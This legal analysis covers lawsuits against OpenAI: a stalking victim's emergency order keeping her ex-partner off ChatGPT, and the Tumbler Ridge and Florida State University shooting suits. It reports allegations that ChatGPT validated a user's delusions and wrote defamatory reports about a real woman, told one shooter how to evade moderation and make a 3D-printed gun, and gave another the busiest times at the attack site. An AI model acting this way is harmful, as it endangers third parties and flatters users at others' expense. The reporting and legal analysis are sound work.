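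British Columbia filed its own suit in the federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. It is seeking money for a replacement school, mental health care and other costs, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province's lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). After such a call, the police might have found a reason to intervene, or they might have spoken to a teenager who had not yet committed a crime and left.

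OpenAI wants the cases heard in Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the victims, police, mental health workers and much of the evidence on causation are in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot compel people to testify. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the account.

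The company has also asked the court to dismiss the suits. It filed that motion several weeks before the unredacted text became public on 7 December, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI denies having the kind of "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It takes a similar position in a woman's Florida lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

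Altman had earlier written in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). He can regret that decision without accepting that the law required OpenAI to alert the police, but his apology makes it hard for the company to argue that doing so would have been unreasonable.

In its motion, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The figures support its claim that the chatbot often behaved well. They also suggest that OpenAI had an unusually clear warning about her, since an ordinary curious user would not run into 1,800 refusals. If many of the refusals came after the June ban, OpenAI will have to explain why it did not notice her second account. The plaintiffs can also cite a *Mother Jones*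 report that ChatGPT told her how to avoid the company's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun.

According to OpenAI, she eventually complained about ChatGPT's newer versions, said she would use another AI tool, and cut her use by more than 90 per cent. A ban or a refusal may not be enough, because the danger can move to a company that knows nothing of the earlier warnings.

### Whether a company should warn the target

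A warning lets the person in danger decide what to do. She can stay with a friend, tell her employer or ask a court for protection, even if the police think the case is too weak to act on. The company may be the only one that knows about the danger, because the user may confide in a chatbot and behave normally with everyone else.

Warning a possible victim is difficult in practice. A chat may contain only a first name, so the company could easily frighten the wrong woman. It may also mistake fiction or a moment of anger for a plan. A warning irreversibly reveals part of a private conversation and may cause a confrontation. Some people would stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they knew the company could warn the person they were angry with, and they might not tell anyone else either.

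A low threshold is especially risky with so many users. Reporting one in a hundred of the estimated 560,000 users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week would mean about 5,600 reports a week, many about ill people who were no danger to anyone. In April, Doe's lawyers asked the court to order warnings if OpenAI had "any reason to believe" that the user threatened somebody. That standard may be sensible for a man who has already faced charges over bomb threats and an assault, but it would produce far too many warnings if applied to hundreds of millions of users.

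When a user has threatened a particular person, privacy is a weaker objection to warning that person than it first appears. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI tried to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, citing the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three grounds and allowed only narrow redactions. She found the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling concerned court papers about a dead user, so it does not settle what OpenAI may tell someone whom a living user has threatened.

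When OpenAI discovers a threat itself, the police are usually better placed to warn the person at risk. They can find that person, check whether the user has a weapon or a criminal record, and judge whether contact would make matters worse. They can only do this if OpenAI tells them early enough, so its threshold for reporting threats to them matters a great deal.

Most of the difficulties are smaller when the target contacts the company first, as Doe did. OpenAI did not have to guess who she was or how to reach her, and confirming that it had found the reports would not have alarmed her. It could have told her whether it had reviewed the user's account and whether he still had access, without disclosing any of his conversations. If he did, she would at least have known in November that she could not count on OpenAI to stop him.

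## The emergency order that kept the user off ChatGPT

Five months after her report to OpenAI, Doe turned to a judge. On 10 April 2026, two days after the criminal court ordered the user's release, Doe asked the San Francisco Superior Court to make OpenAI:

1. cut him off from his ChatGPT account and every other OpenAI product;
2. make sure he had not opened new accounts;
3. tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT;
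4. warn the police and any other potential victims named in his chats, if it had any reason to think he was a threat;
5. preserve his complete chat logs and account records, and give her copies.

She asked for an immediate temporary restraining order, followed by a preliminary injunction that would last while the lawsuit was pending. She also asked for early access to OpenAI's internal messages about the weapons flag, the restored account and her report.

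### The sliding scale

A California judge deciding whether to issue a temporary order considers how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and whether she would suffer more without the order than the defendant would under it. A stronger showing on one point reduces what she has to show on the other, so a plaintiff in serious danger can get an order even if her claim is uncertain, as long as she has some chance of winning.

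Doe's lawyers argued only one of her six claims, negligence, because one promising claim is enough. They said OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to validate delusions, had failed to warn anyone about the user, and had let him back in and then ignored her report. As evidence of the harm she faced, they listed the reports, the threats and her thoughts of suicide, and called it "a certainty" that he would go straight back to ChatGPT. They argued that the order would not harm OpenAI, since it could close one account "with the click of a button" and the cost of complying was "zero".

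That is nearly true of the suspension but not of the warnings. To issue the warnings, an employee would have had to read the chats of a man who said he had put thousands of hours into ChatGPT, then decide which of the people he mentioned were in danger. Doe's lawyers answered that OpenAI had already promised the Canadian government it would do this after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. However, the four promises in O'Leary's letter included better referrals to the police but no warnings to potential victims.

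The lawyers also did not address OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, which meant that a newer model would have answered the user in April. They used GPT-4o's design to argue that OpenAI had been negligent, but did not explain why newer models would also reinforce his delusions. Their fear was still reasonable, since he could have pasted his old reports into a new chat and asked for more.

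A ban on ChatGPT also could not stop him from phoning Doe, which is how he had delivered most of the threats. She could not show how much safer the ban would make her, but she probably didn't need to, because it would burden OpenAI so little.

### What OpenAI had already agreed to

Doe's lawyers first contacted OpenAI's lawyers on 8 April. They asked the company to terminate the user's account, tell Doe about any attempt to use it, alert other victims and the police, and hand over the logs. On 9 April, after Doe's lawyers announced their court application, OpenAI offered to suspend the user's accounts "pending a full review" and to take some steps against new ones. It committed to nothing else. Doe's lawyers replied in the application that the offer "rings hollow", because OpenAI had cut off the user's access in August and reversed that decision a day later.

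OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, according to Bloomberg Government. The emergency application makes that date more plausible than the complaint does. Doe's lawyers write in the application that the account was active until they "demanded action", which they first did on 8 April. OpenAI may have locked the account that day and told them the next.

### Judge Kahn's order

Doe filed her application on a Friday, and Judge Harold Kahn heard it the following Monday, 13 April. He ordered that the user's "accounts will remain suspended" until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. He also told OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers copies of the chat logs by 17 April.

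| Doe's request | OpenAI's offer of 9 April | Reported order of 13 April |
|---|---|---|
| No access to ChatGPT or other OpenAI products | Suspend his accounts during a review | Accounts suspended until 6 May |
| No new accounts | Unspecified steps to prevent them | None reported |
| Notice to Doe of attempts to use ChatGPT | No commitment | None reported |
| Warnings to other targets and the police | No commitment | None reported |
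| Chat logs and account records | No commitment | Chat logs to her lawyers by 17 April; no order on account records reported |

There are also no reports that Kahn granted early access to OpenAI's internal messages. He may have refused the requests with no reported outcome, put them off until May, or granted some of them in a written order that the short published accounts don't describe. Volokh, who wrote one of those accounts for The Volokh Conspiracy, had a meeting that morning and relied on his research assistant's notes of the hearing.

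OpenAI had already locked the account, and Kahn's order barred the company from unlocking it before 6 May. That restriction was useful given the events of August, but Jay Edelson, the founder of Doe's law firm, gave the order too much credit when he said that the judge had needed "less than one business day" to take a step the company had resisted for months.

The chat logs were the bigger gain for Doe, since OpenAI had not agreed to hand them over. If the logs arrived on time, her lawyers had 19 days to read them before the next hearing. They could look for plans against Doe, evidence of how ChatGPT had answered the user, and the names of other people at risk. Unless the court restricted their use of the logs, they could also warn those people themselves, which would have achieved part of Doe's fourth request without OpenAI's help.

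The order is weak evidence that Doe will win her case. Keeping a locked account locked for 23 days was such a small burden on OpenAI that Kahn could have ordered it even with serious doubts about the negligence claim.

No published report of the 6 May hearing has come to light, so it is unclear whether the court extended the suspension, whether OpenAI produced the logs, or what they showed. The court file should show whether the suspension was extended, and perhaps whether the logs were produced. It is less likely to reveal their contents, because litigants often exchange private material on condition that it stays confidential. If the order lapsed in May, OpenAI could then decide whether to let the user back in.

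### The speech objection

OpenAI told Kahn that the order might violate the user's rights under the First Amendment, which protects speech from interference by the government, including the courts. OpenAI relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 Supreme Court decision. North Carolina had made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networking sites that allowed children to join. Lester Packingham broke this law by posting on Facebook to celebrate the dismissal of a traffic ticket. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it blocked a lot of harmless speech, but said the state could pass narrower laws, such as one against contacting children.

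According to the notes of Volokh's assistant, OpenAI gave the example of a man who uses ChatGPT to look up information. An order that blocks him from the service "for any purpose" also stops him from asking about a recipe or a bus timetable. (Whether the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies is a separate question, and part of OpenAI's wider defence.)

The comparison with *Packingham* is limited because Kahn's order was much narrower. North Carolina's law covered thousands of people and many of the main places where Americans talk to one another. Kahn's order covered one man and one company's products for about three weeks. The user could still publish whatever he liked and use another company's chatbot. These options made the order less of a burden on him, but they also weakened its protection for Doe.

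The user's position was better than Packingham's in one respect, though, because he had no conviction. The Supreme Court was also troubled that North Carolina was restricting people who had already served their sentences. A judge has even less justification for restricting a man after a court has released him and dropped the charges.

Volokh raised a different problem, that the court was acting on the user through OpenAI. He cited two cases about officials pressuring middlemen. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for the young and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressing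 insurers and banks to drop the group because it supported gun rights. The Supreme Court ruled that, if the accusation was true, the regulator had violated the First Amendment.

In both cases, officials were allegedly trying to suppress views or books they disliked. Kahn was responding to evidence of stalking, and nothing suggests that he cared about the user's opinions on breathing. He was also a judge ruling after a hearing, whereas the Supreme Court objected in *Bantam Books* partly because no judge had supervised the commission. But the Court also objected that the commission had given publishers and distributors no notice or hearing before listing a book, and Kahn likewise ruled without notifying or hearing from the user.

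### The man who was not in court

The user was not a party to the lawsuit, and he had no lawyer at the hearing. Volokh pointed out in *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026), posted on The Volokh Conspiracy before the ruling, that Doe's lawyers had not discussed the user's speech. The sliding-scale test, as they presented it, compares the harm to the plaintiff with the harm to the defendant, so it did not clearly account for harm to the user, who was neither. OpenAI did speak up for him, although it had just shut him out itself. By the assistant's account, the judge did not discuss the point.

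In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down even a ten-day order for this reason. A Maryland judge had banned a white supremacist group from holding rallies, and no one had tried to tell the group about the hearing. The user's case is different because Kahn did not stop him from speaking in public. Doe also had a good reason not to contact him. But she could have asked the court to notify him another way, or to appoint someone to speak for him if he was too ill to do so himself.

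One response is that nobody has a constitutional right to an account with a private company. OpenAI's terms, as archived by ConductAtlas (2026), let it suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". A Vermont court said in a footnote, in an unrelated case about planned changes to OpenAI's software, that a user's access to the platform was, strictly speaking, "a contract matter" (ruling on the Vermont Judiciary's website).

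Volokh agrees that OpenAI could choose to ban the user, but he objects to a court requiring it to. In April the order probably didn't deprive the user of any access, because OpenAI had already suspended him and gave no sign of wanting to reinstate him before 6 May. The order would matter much more if OpenAI decided he was harmless and a judge still forbade it to restore his access.

His arrest and commitment are a weaker answer. The state can limit what a prisoner or a committed patient reads and writes because it already controls the rest of his life, but by 13 April it no longer had that control over this man. Volokh accepts that an emergency order might be justified, especially if a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously ill. The criminal court had found this man unfit for trial, which supports the view that he was seriously ill, but no court had found that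 he committed a crime.

Volokh also asks whether a judge could cut off a suspected criminal's Gmail. The question is awkward for Doe because the user also harassed her by email and telephone, and few people would want a court to take away both without first hearing from him. Her best reply is that, if her allegations are right, ChatGPT wrote the worst of his messages and told him he was sane, which email and telephone services did not do. He could also lose ChatGPT without losing touch with his doctor, his lawyer or his family.

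The temporary order seems defensible, mainly because it was brief and OpenAI had already done most of what it required. A preliminary injunction would be harder to justify on the same basis, because it could stay in place for years while the lawsuit continued, and the court would have had plenty of time to hear from the user first.

### Would a narrower order have worked?

Kahn could have let the user keep ChatGPT but told OpenAI to block any request about Doe. This would have answered OpenAI's objection about harmless uses. But the user could have got round such a filter by misspelling her name or calling her "my ex", and it would not have protected anyone else he might threaten. Human reviewers could have caught more, but only by reading everything he wrote, which would have taken away his privacy.

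Doe could also have sought an order against the user himself. California allows people to apply for restraining orders against former partners, and a judge can grant a temporary one before hearing the other side. The accused person must then receive the papers and a chance to answer, usually within about three weeks. Such an order could forbid him to harass Doe by any means, whether or not he used a chatbot. Her lawyers were apparently considering one, since they said they wanted the logs partly to help her get "an additional order of protection". But a delusional man might not obey a restraining order, while an order against OpenAI doesn't depend on his cooperation.

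A better compromise would have been to forbid OpenAI to restore the account without giving Doe, say, a week's notice. She feared another sudden reversal, and a week would have given her time to go back to court and the court time to hear from the user. OpenAI would have remained free to decide who used its product, so the speech objection would have been much weaker. This would probably have protected her about as well as Kahn's order did for the three weeks in April and May.

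Suspending the user's accounts under any of these orders does not necessarily keep him off ChatGPT, because OpenAI has let people use a basic version without an account since 2024. To enforce a complete ban, the company would have to recognise him by his device, his internet connection or what he typed. Its failure to spot the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account suggests that this would be difficult.

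### Can a court hand over someone's chats?

The order to produce the logs intruded on the user more than the suspension did. He had lost access to ChatGPT anyway, but now his former girlfriend's lawyers would read his conversations with it.

The Stored Communications Act, the federal law that OpenAI cited in the Tumbler Ridge cases, could prevent Doe from getting the user's chat logs from OpenAI. The Act bans disclosing the contents of people's messages. It has exceptions, including one for giving information to the authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but none for ordinary civil lawsuits. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court therefore refused to let Apple obtain a website's emails from the site's email provider. If the Act covers ChatGPT in the same way, Doe would normally have to get the logs from the user himself or get his consent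 for OpenAI to release them.

It is doubtful that the Act covers ChatGPT. An email company carries messages between other people, while a person who writes to ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own system. The Act lets the recipient of a message agree to its disclosure, and OpenAI seems much more like a recipient than a carrier. The user could reply that the Act also protects material a company stores or processes for a customer, but that protection applies only if the company may not look at the contents for other purposes. OpenAI reviews some chats for safety and, unless users opt out, may train its models on them.

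Even if the Act applied, it would not have prevented everything Doe asked for. OpenAI could still have gone to the police in a real emergency. It could probably also have told her when he tried to log in, since the Act restricts disclosing the contents of messages far more tightly than disclosing records of when someone used a service.

In the most recent ruling, Judge Corley favoured disclosure in the Tumbler Ridge cases because OpenAI failed to convince her that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she called OpenAI's request to seal all the logs "particularly inappropriate", because the press had already published many of the conversations. The plaintiffs had asked for the redactions she allowed, including those of advice on making weapons. She also noted, when addressing British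 Columbia's privacy law, that nobody from the province had claimed a privacy interest in the material.

Corley's ruling helps Doe, but not decisively. Corley is a federal trial judge, so her ruling does not bind a California state court, and she found only that OpenAI had failed to make its case. The shooter was also dead, while Doe's former partner is alive and might well claim a privacy interest if asked. On the other hand, Corley was deciding whether the public could read the shooter's logs, while Kahn ordered OpenAI to give the former partner's logs only to Doe's lawyers.

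An earlier ruling, in the copyright suits by the *New York Times* and others against OpenAI, dealt with disclosure to opposing lawyers. On 5 January 2026 (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*), the federal judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had wanted to search them and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein rejected this proposal and the company's privacy objection.

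Stein reasoned that people give their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, so they have a weaker claim to privacy than someone whose phone calls are secretly recorded. He also relied on three safeguards, listed in the law firm Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*. The court had cut the sample from billions of conversations to 20 million, OpenAI would remove details that identified users, and a confidentiality order limited who could see what remained.

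The first two safeguards don't help in Doe's case because she needs one man's conversations, perhaps all of them, and her lawyers already know who he is. The remaining safeguard is confidentiality. Kahn reportedly ordered the logs to go to her legal team, which may mean that he restricted who else could read them, but neither published account mentions such a restriction.

Doe's need for the logs is also much greater than a newspaper's need for a stranger's chats. OpenAI could have searched the account for her name and produced only the matches, which would have protected more of the user's privacy. But that search would miss conversations about helicopters or his sanity score, which would show whether ChatGPT made him worse. Doe would also have to trust the company she is suing to choose the evidence.

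It would be fairer to give her lawyers everything but let them show Doe and the police only what concerns her safety or someone else's. The court would also need to be careful about what became public later. If ChatGPT wrote the reports, the logs contain private details of both Doe's and the user's family, health and finances, and publishing the logs in full would spread the reports further than he did.

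## Negligence and negligent entrustment: what OpenAI may owe someone who never used its product

Judge Kahn could keep the user's account locked for three weeks without deciding whether OpenAI had wronged Doe. To win damages for negligence, Doe has to prove that OpenAI owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered actual damage. A judge decides whether a duty exists, so OpenAI can contest that element in a demurrer, before any witness testifies. The other three normally go to a jury.

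Duty is the hardest element for Doe to establish, because she never used ChatGPT, had no contract with OpenAI, and was harmed by someone else. Breach depends on what a reasonably careful company would have done. Edelson PC alleges breaches in GPT-4o's design, in the lack of warnings and in the handling of the user's account. OpenAI's usage policies would help Doe with a jury, since a company cannot easily argue that careful people tolerate conduct that its own policies prohibit. But a company's rules may be stricter than the law requires, and failing to enforce them is not automatically negligent.

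To prove causation, Doe has to show that more care from OpenAI would have spared her some of the harm. She has her sworn account of panic attacks and thoughts of suicide as evidence of damage, but California limits when a person can be compensated for emotional distress alone.

### Failing to protect and creating a danger

In California, a person generally has no legal duty to help a stranger in danger, even when helping would be easy. There are two main exceptions. A person who helped create the danger may have to protect the victim from it, and so may someone who has a special relationship with the victim or with the dangerous person, as a school has with its pupils.

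Doe's lawyers rely on the first exception and cite *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001). In that case, a highway officer stopped a speeding car and directed it onto a freeway median, where a pickup truck hit it. The California Supreme Court held that the officer owed the people in the car a duty of care, which included not exposing them to unreasonable risk from the foreseeable conduct of other drivers.

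The emergency application replaces the court's mention of foreseeable *negligent* conduct with an ellipsis. The rule is much the same without those words, but *Lugtu* involved a careless truck driver, while Doe accuses her former partner of harassing her on purpose. Judges are more reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crimes.

*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) may be a closer precedent. A Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers raced to reach him, and one forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, which had given its listeners a reason to drive recklessly. If the logs show that ChatGPT gave a deluded man reasons to pursue Doe, her lawyers could make a similar argument.

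OpenAI can cite *Modisette v. Apple* (2018) in its defense. A driver using FaceTime crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple should have made the app lock itself in moving cars, but a California appeals court found that Apple owed them no duty. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court applying California law found that a website's operator owed no duty to a man who had used the site to meet the dealer who sold him a fatal dose of drugs. The site had only connected people, through features that worked the same way for everyone.

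Both cases differ from Doe's in ways that help her. Apple knew nothing about that particular driver, while OpenAI had banned this user and corresponded with him. And if ChatGPT wrote the reports about Doe, it did more than connect people.

### How far a chatbot company resembles a therapist

The best-known case on special relationships is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

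The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist has the same duty if professional standards should have led to that conclusion. Reasonable care might mean warning the person, calling the police or doing something else, depending on the circumstances.

OpenAI resembles the psychologist because a user may confide only in ChatGPT. But a therapist hears everything the patient says in a session, is trained to judge danger, and has accepted responsibility for the patient's care. OpenAI sells subscriptions, and no employee reads most of the conversations. The comparison is stronger once a human reviews an account, because the reviewer's job is to judge from the user's own words whether he is dangerous.

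Courts also consider how much control the defendant has over the dangerous person. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued the sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee. An appeals court allowed the claim against the governing body because coaches had to register with it and follow its rules. It dismissed the claim against the Olympic Committee, which had no such relationship with the coach or the athletes, and the California Supreme Court agreed with that dismissal. OpenAI also sets rules for its users and can ban them. But a stalker banned from ChatGPT can still phone his victim, whereas barring a coach from the sport cuts off much of his access to young athletes.

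OpenAI rejected this comparison in the Tumbler Ridge cases, describing a patient who "makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. That wording resembles a California statute, first passed in 1985, that narrowed *Tarasoff*. A therapist is now liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

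Doe was easy to identify, but no public evidence shows that the user told ChatGPT he would hurt her. Without such a threat in the logs, she could lose on this theory even if the court treated OpenAI like a therapist. Her lawyers could argue that the statute protects only psychotherapists, but a judge is unlikely to impose a stricter duty on a software company than on a doctor treating the same man. This may be why they based the emergency application on *Lugtu* and did not cite *Tarasoff*.

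### Policy reasons for limiting the duty

In *Brown*, the California Supreme Court also set the order in which judges consider these questions. They first ask whether the defendant created the danger or had a special relationship. They weigh the policy factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) only if the answer is yes. Those factors can limit or remove a duty but cannot create one, so Doe has to do more than show that the harm was foreseeable.

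Under *Rowland*, a judge considers how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered it, and how closely it is connected with the defendant's conduct. The judge also weighs moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on defendants and the community, and the availability of insurance.

Judges apply these factors to a whole category of cases, so the result depends heavily on how they define the category. Requiring AI companies to protect strangers from their users would impose an enormous duty, much larger than requiring reasonable care before a company readmits someone it has banned as dangerous. The ban makes harm easier to foresee, and the extra work might consist of reading the user's file before unlocking the account.

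Even the smaller duty would have drawbacks. A company afraid of lawsuits over restored accounts might leave innocent people banned permanently. It might also look for dangerous users less often if finding them exposed it to liability. Doe could reply that OpenAI has other strong reasons to look for people planning mass killings. And if the law also covers what a company *should* have known, deliberate ignorance may not protect it.

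### The car keys

The first of Doe's six claims is negligent entrustment, under which a person who gives a dangerous thing to someone they know is unfit to use it can be liable for the harm that results. For example, a woman who hands her car keys to a friend she knows is drunk can be liable to a pedestrian he hits. The claim avoids much of the argument about special relationships because handing over the keys is itself a careless act.

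The usual sources for the rule are two sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under Section 390, someone who supplies a "chattel" (movable property) to a person likely to use it dangerously because of youth, inexperience or another reason can be liable for the resulting physical harm. Section 308 is broader and covers letting someone use a thing, or engage in an activity, that the defendant controls.

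Section 390 fits an online account badly because the user received no movable property, and Doe's injuries are mostly distress and damage to her reputation. Section 308 is more promising because OpenAI controls access to ChatGPT. OpenAI had more control than the woman with the car, since it could have ended the user's access at any time, while she cannot do much once her friend has driven off.

Most entrustment cases involve physical things such as vehicles. OpenAI can argue that extending the rule to accounts would make every email provider responsible for its customers' behaviour. A court could answer that objection by holding a provider liable only if it knew, or should have known, that the particular customer was dangerous.

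The danger the supplier knew about must also be connected to the harm. California's standard jury instruction for cars requires the driver's unfitness to have been a substantial factor in causing the injury. If a man lends his car to a friend with poor eyesight, and the friend uses it to rob a bank, knowing about the eyesight does not make the lender responsible for the robbery. OpenAI's flag in August was about weapons, but Doe is suing over harassment, so she has to argue that the flag showed the user was dangerous in general, or rely on what OpenAI learned later.

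The *Restatement* rule depends on whether the defendant supplied or controlled the thing, so OpenAI OpCo, which ran ChatGPT, is the most obvious of the five defendants for this claim.

### Why the restored account matters most

OpenAI banned the user and then restored his account, even though it had accused him of activity involving weapons of mass killing. Restoring the account was an act, not just a failure to police a customer, so Doe can challenge the decision without proving a special relationship.

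The lawyer Nathan Mubasher told Daily Journal that restoring the account was an "institutional decision" and "significantly harder to defend" than the chatbot's behaviour. A jury would probably see it that way, since jurors can judge whether someone should have unlocked an account more easily than they can decide how a company should train a language model. But Mubasher assumes that a person made the decision with full information, which Doe has yet to prove.

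OpenAI could argue that the restoration only returned matters to where they stood on 27 August and created no new danger. That argument is weak, because the same is true of a man who takes a drunk friend's keys and gives them back an hour later. The man might argue that he had no right to withhold his friend's car, but OpenAI cannot say that about its own product. Its better defence is that the flag was false, in which case it had no knowledge of any danger to act on.

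The restoration was one of several decisions, and OpenAI had different information at each stage:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What it had received by then | Weakness in Doe's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Restored the account | The weapons flag and an appeal it had rejected | The flag may have been false, and it did not concern harassment |
| Later, date unknown | Restored the Pro subscription | A link to a report on Doe and a frantic email from the user | Perhaps nobody opened the link or understood the email |
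| From 13 November 2025 | Apparently left the account open | Doe's report naming the user as her stalker | OpenAI took no new step |

Doe's lawyers mention the restored Pro subscription only briefly, but it may be their best example of OpenAI acting after it knew of the misuse. By then, the user had sent the safety team evidence of the misuse Doe complains of. If the same employee read his emails and restored his paid plan, OpenAI could not blame the mistake on a faulty weapons filter.

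By November, OpenAI had been told about the exact kind of harm at issue, but Doe's complaint is that it failed to act. She can argue that the company was still acting, because ChatGPT kept answering the user for as long as he had access. Section 308 helps her because it covers *permitting* a person to use a thing. The argument would be less convincing against a telephone company, which transmits a stalker's words without writing them.

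Doe could also argue that OpenAI's reply to her created a duty of care. A person who starts to protect someone may acquire a duty to do it carefully, especially if the other person relies on the effort or the effort makes matters worse. But Doe has not alleged that she relied on the reply.

### The Florida State University suits

OpenAI has argued against a duty to warn in lawsuits over the shooting at Florida State University (FSU) on 17 April 2025. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, killed two people and injured others. Elizabeth Mall, one of the injured, sued in a Florida federal court in July 2026. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Ikner told ChatGPT about bullying, loneliness and depression, and discussed several school shootings with it. He uploaded photographs of a Glock handgun and a shotgun, and the chatbot explained how to use the guns.

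He also asked how many deaths it would take for a school shooting to get national attention. ChatGPT answered that three or more was often enough. When he asked when the student union was busiest, it told him weekday lunchtimes, typically from 11.30 to 1.30. On the day of the attack he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU, and what would happen to the shooter. He drove towards the student union at about 11.57 and began his attack there.

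Mall acknowledges that ChatGPT advised Ikner to seek therapy and twice gave him a suicide hotline response. Prosecutors describe the conversation about timing more damningly than she does, saying ChatGPT advised him which place and time would allow for the most potential victims, as Martin (2026) reported in *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*. If he asked only when the building was busy, the question was harmless on its own, and OpenAI would have had to connect it with the guns and the school shootings to see the danger.

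The widow in Martin's report sued in May, and a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI responded publicly that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026).

In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one woman's suit. It argued, in Law360's summary, that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. The company later asked for three suits to be dismissed, arguing that chatbots are not liable when people use factual information to commit crimes, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. There are no reports of a ruling on either request.

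The claim that OpenAI "could not have known" depends on what counts as a company's knowledge. Ikner had typed the warning signs into OpenAI's system, but Mall does not allege that any employee read them before the attack. She alleges that ChatGPT failed to escalate the conversations to a person. To show that OpenAI had a system for doing so, she quotes a post the company published in August 2025. That was four months after the shooting, so she will need evidence of what the company was doing in April.

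OpenAI will find it harder to claim ignorance in Doe's case because it had already banned the user once and Doe had named him in her report. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had also flagged and banned an account, for "gun violence activity and planning" according to a lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). But Doe is the only victim in these cases known to have written to the company first.

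Her notice was more specific about the victim than Ikner's conversations were, but less specific about violence. OpenAI therefore had clear notice that the reports would probably continue, but weaker notice of the threats that followed. A Florida ruling would not bind a California court, though it could influence the judge in San Francisco.

### The claim that OpenAI should have warned people

Doe's fifth claim is negligent failure to warn, which, unlike her separate strict-liability claim, requires proof of carelessness. In the complaint, Edelson PC combines two warnings. One is a general warning to the public that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and produce authoritative-looking psychological analyses of real people. The other is a specific warning that the firm says OpenAI should have given after flagging the user and again after hearing from Doe.

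A general warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The user had dismissed everyone who doubted him, so a notice on a website would probably not have changed his mind. Doe had already seen the danger. The people who received the reports might have benefited, but the copies in her exhibits already carry a warning of sorts. Edelson PC argues that warnings would have helped "Defendants themselves" to detect the danger. This argument is hard to follow because the same claim rests on the allegation that OpenAI knew, or should have known, about the danger.

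The specific warning has a similar problem, since Doe already knew about the flag and the stalking. To recover damages on this claim, she would have to show that OpenAI could have told her something new that would have changed what she did. Other people named in the logs might have a better claim, but Doe cannot recover for their injuries.

### Proving causation when someone else commits the crime

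California courts ask whether the defendant's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. It does not have to be the only or main cause, but it must be more than remote or trivial. Negligence generally does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. Doe's lawyers cite *Yanez v. Plummer* (2013) for the test, but that case arose from a railway worker's dispute with a lawyer, so it offers little guidance on crimes by a third person.

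Even if OpenAI had kept the ban in place, the user could still have phoned Doe, circulated his old reports or switched to another chatbot. Doe has to show that her account of what caused the harm is more likely than not, which doesn't require ruling out every such possibility. Her case is fairly direct for reports that ChatGPT wrote after 29 August, but for the voicemails she has to prove that months of further agreement from ChatGPT made him more threatening. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, told Daily Journal that he considered the causation "very attenuated" and the claims "perhaps a bridge too far".

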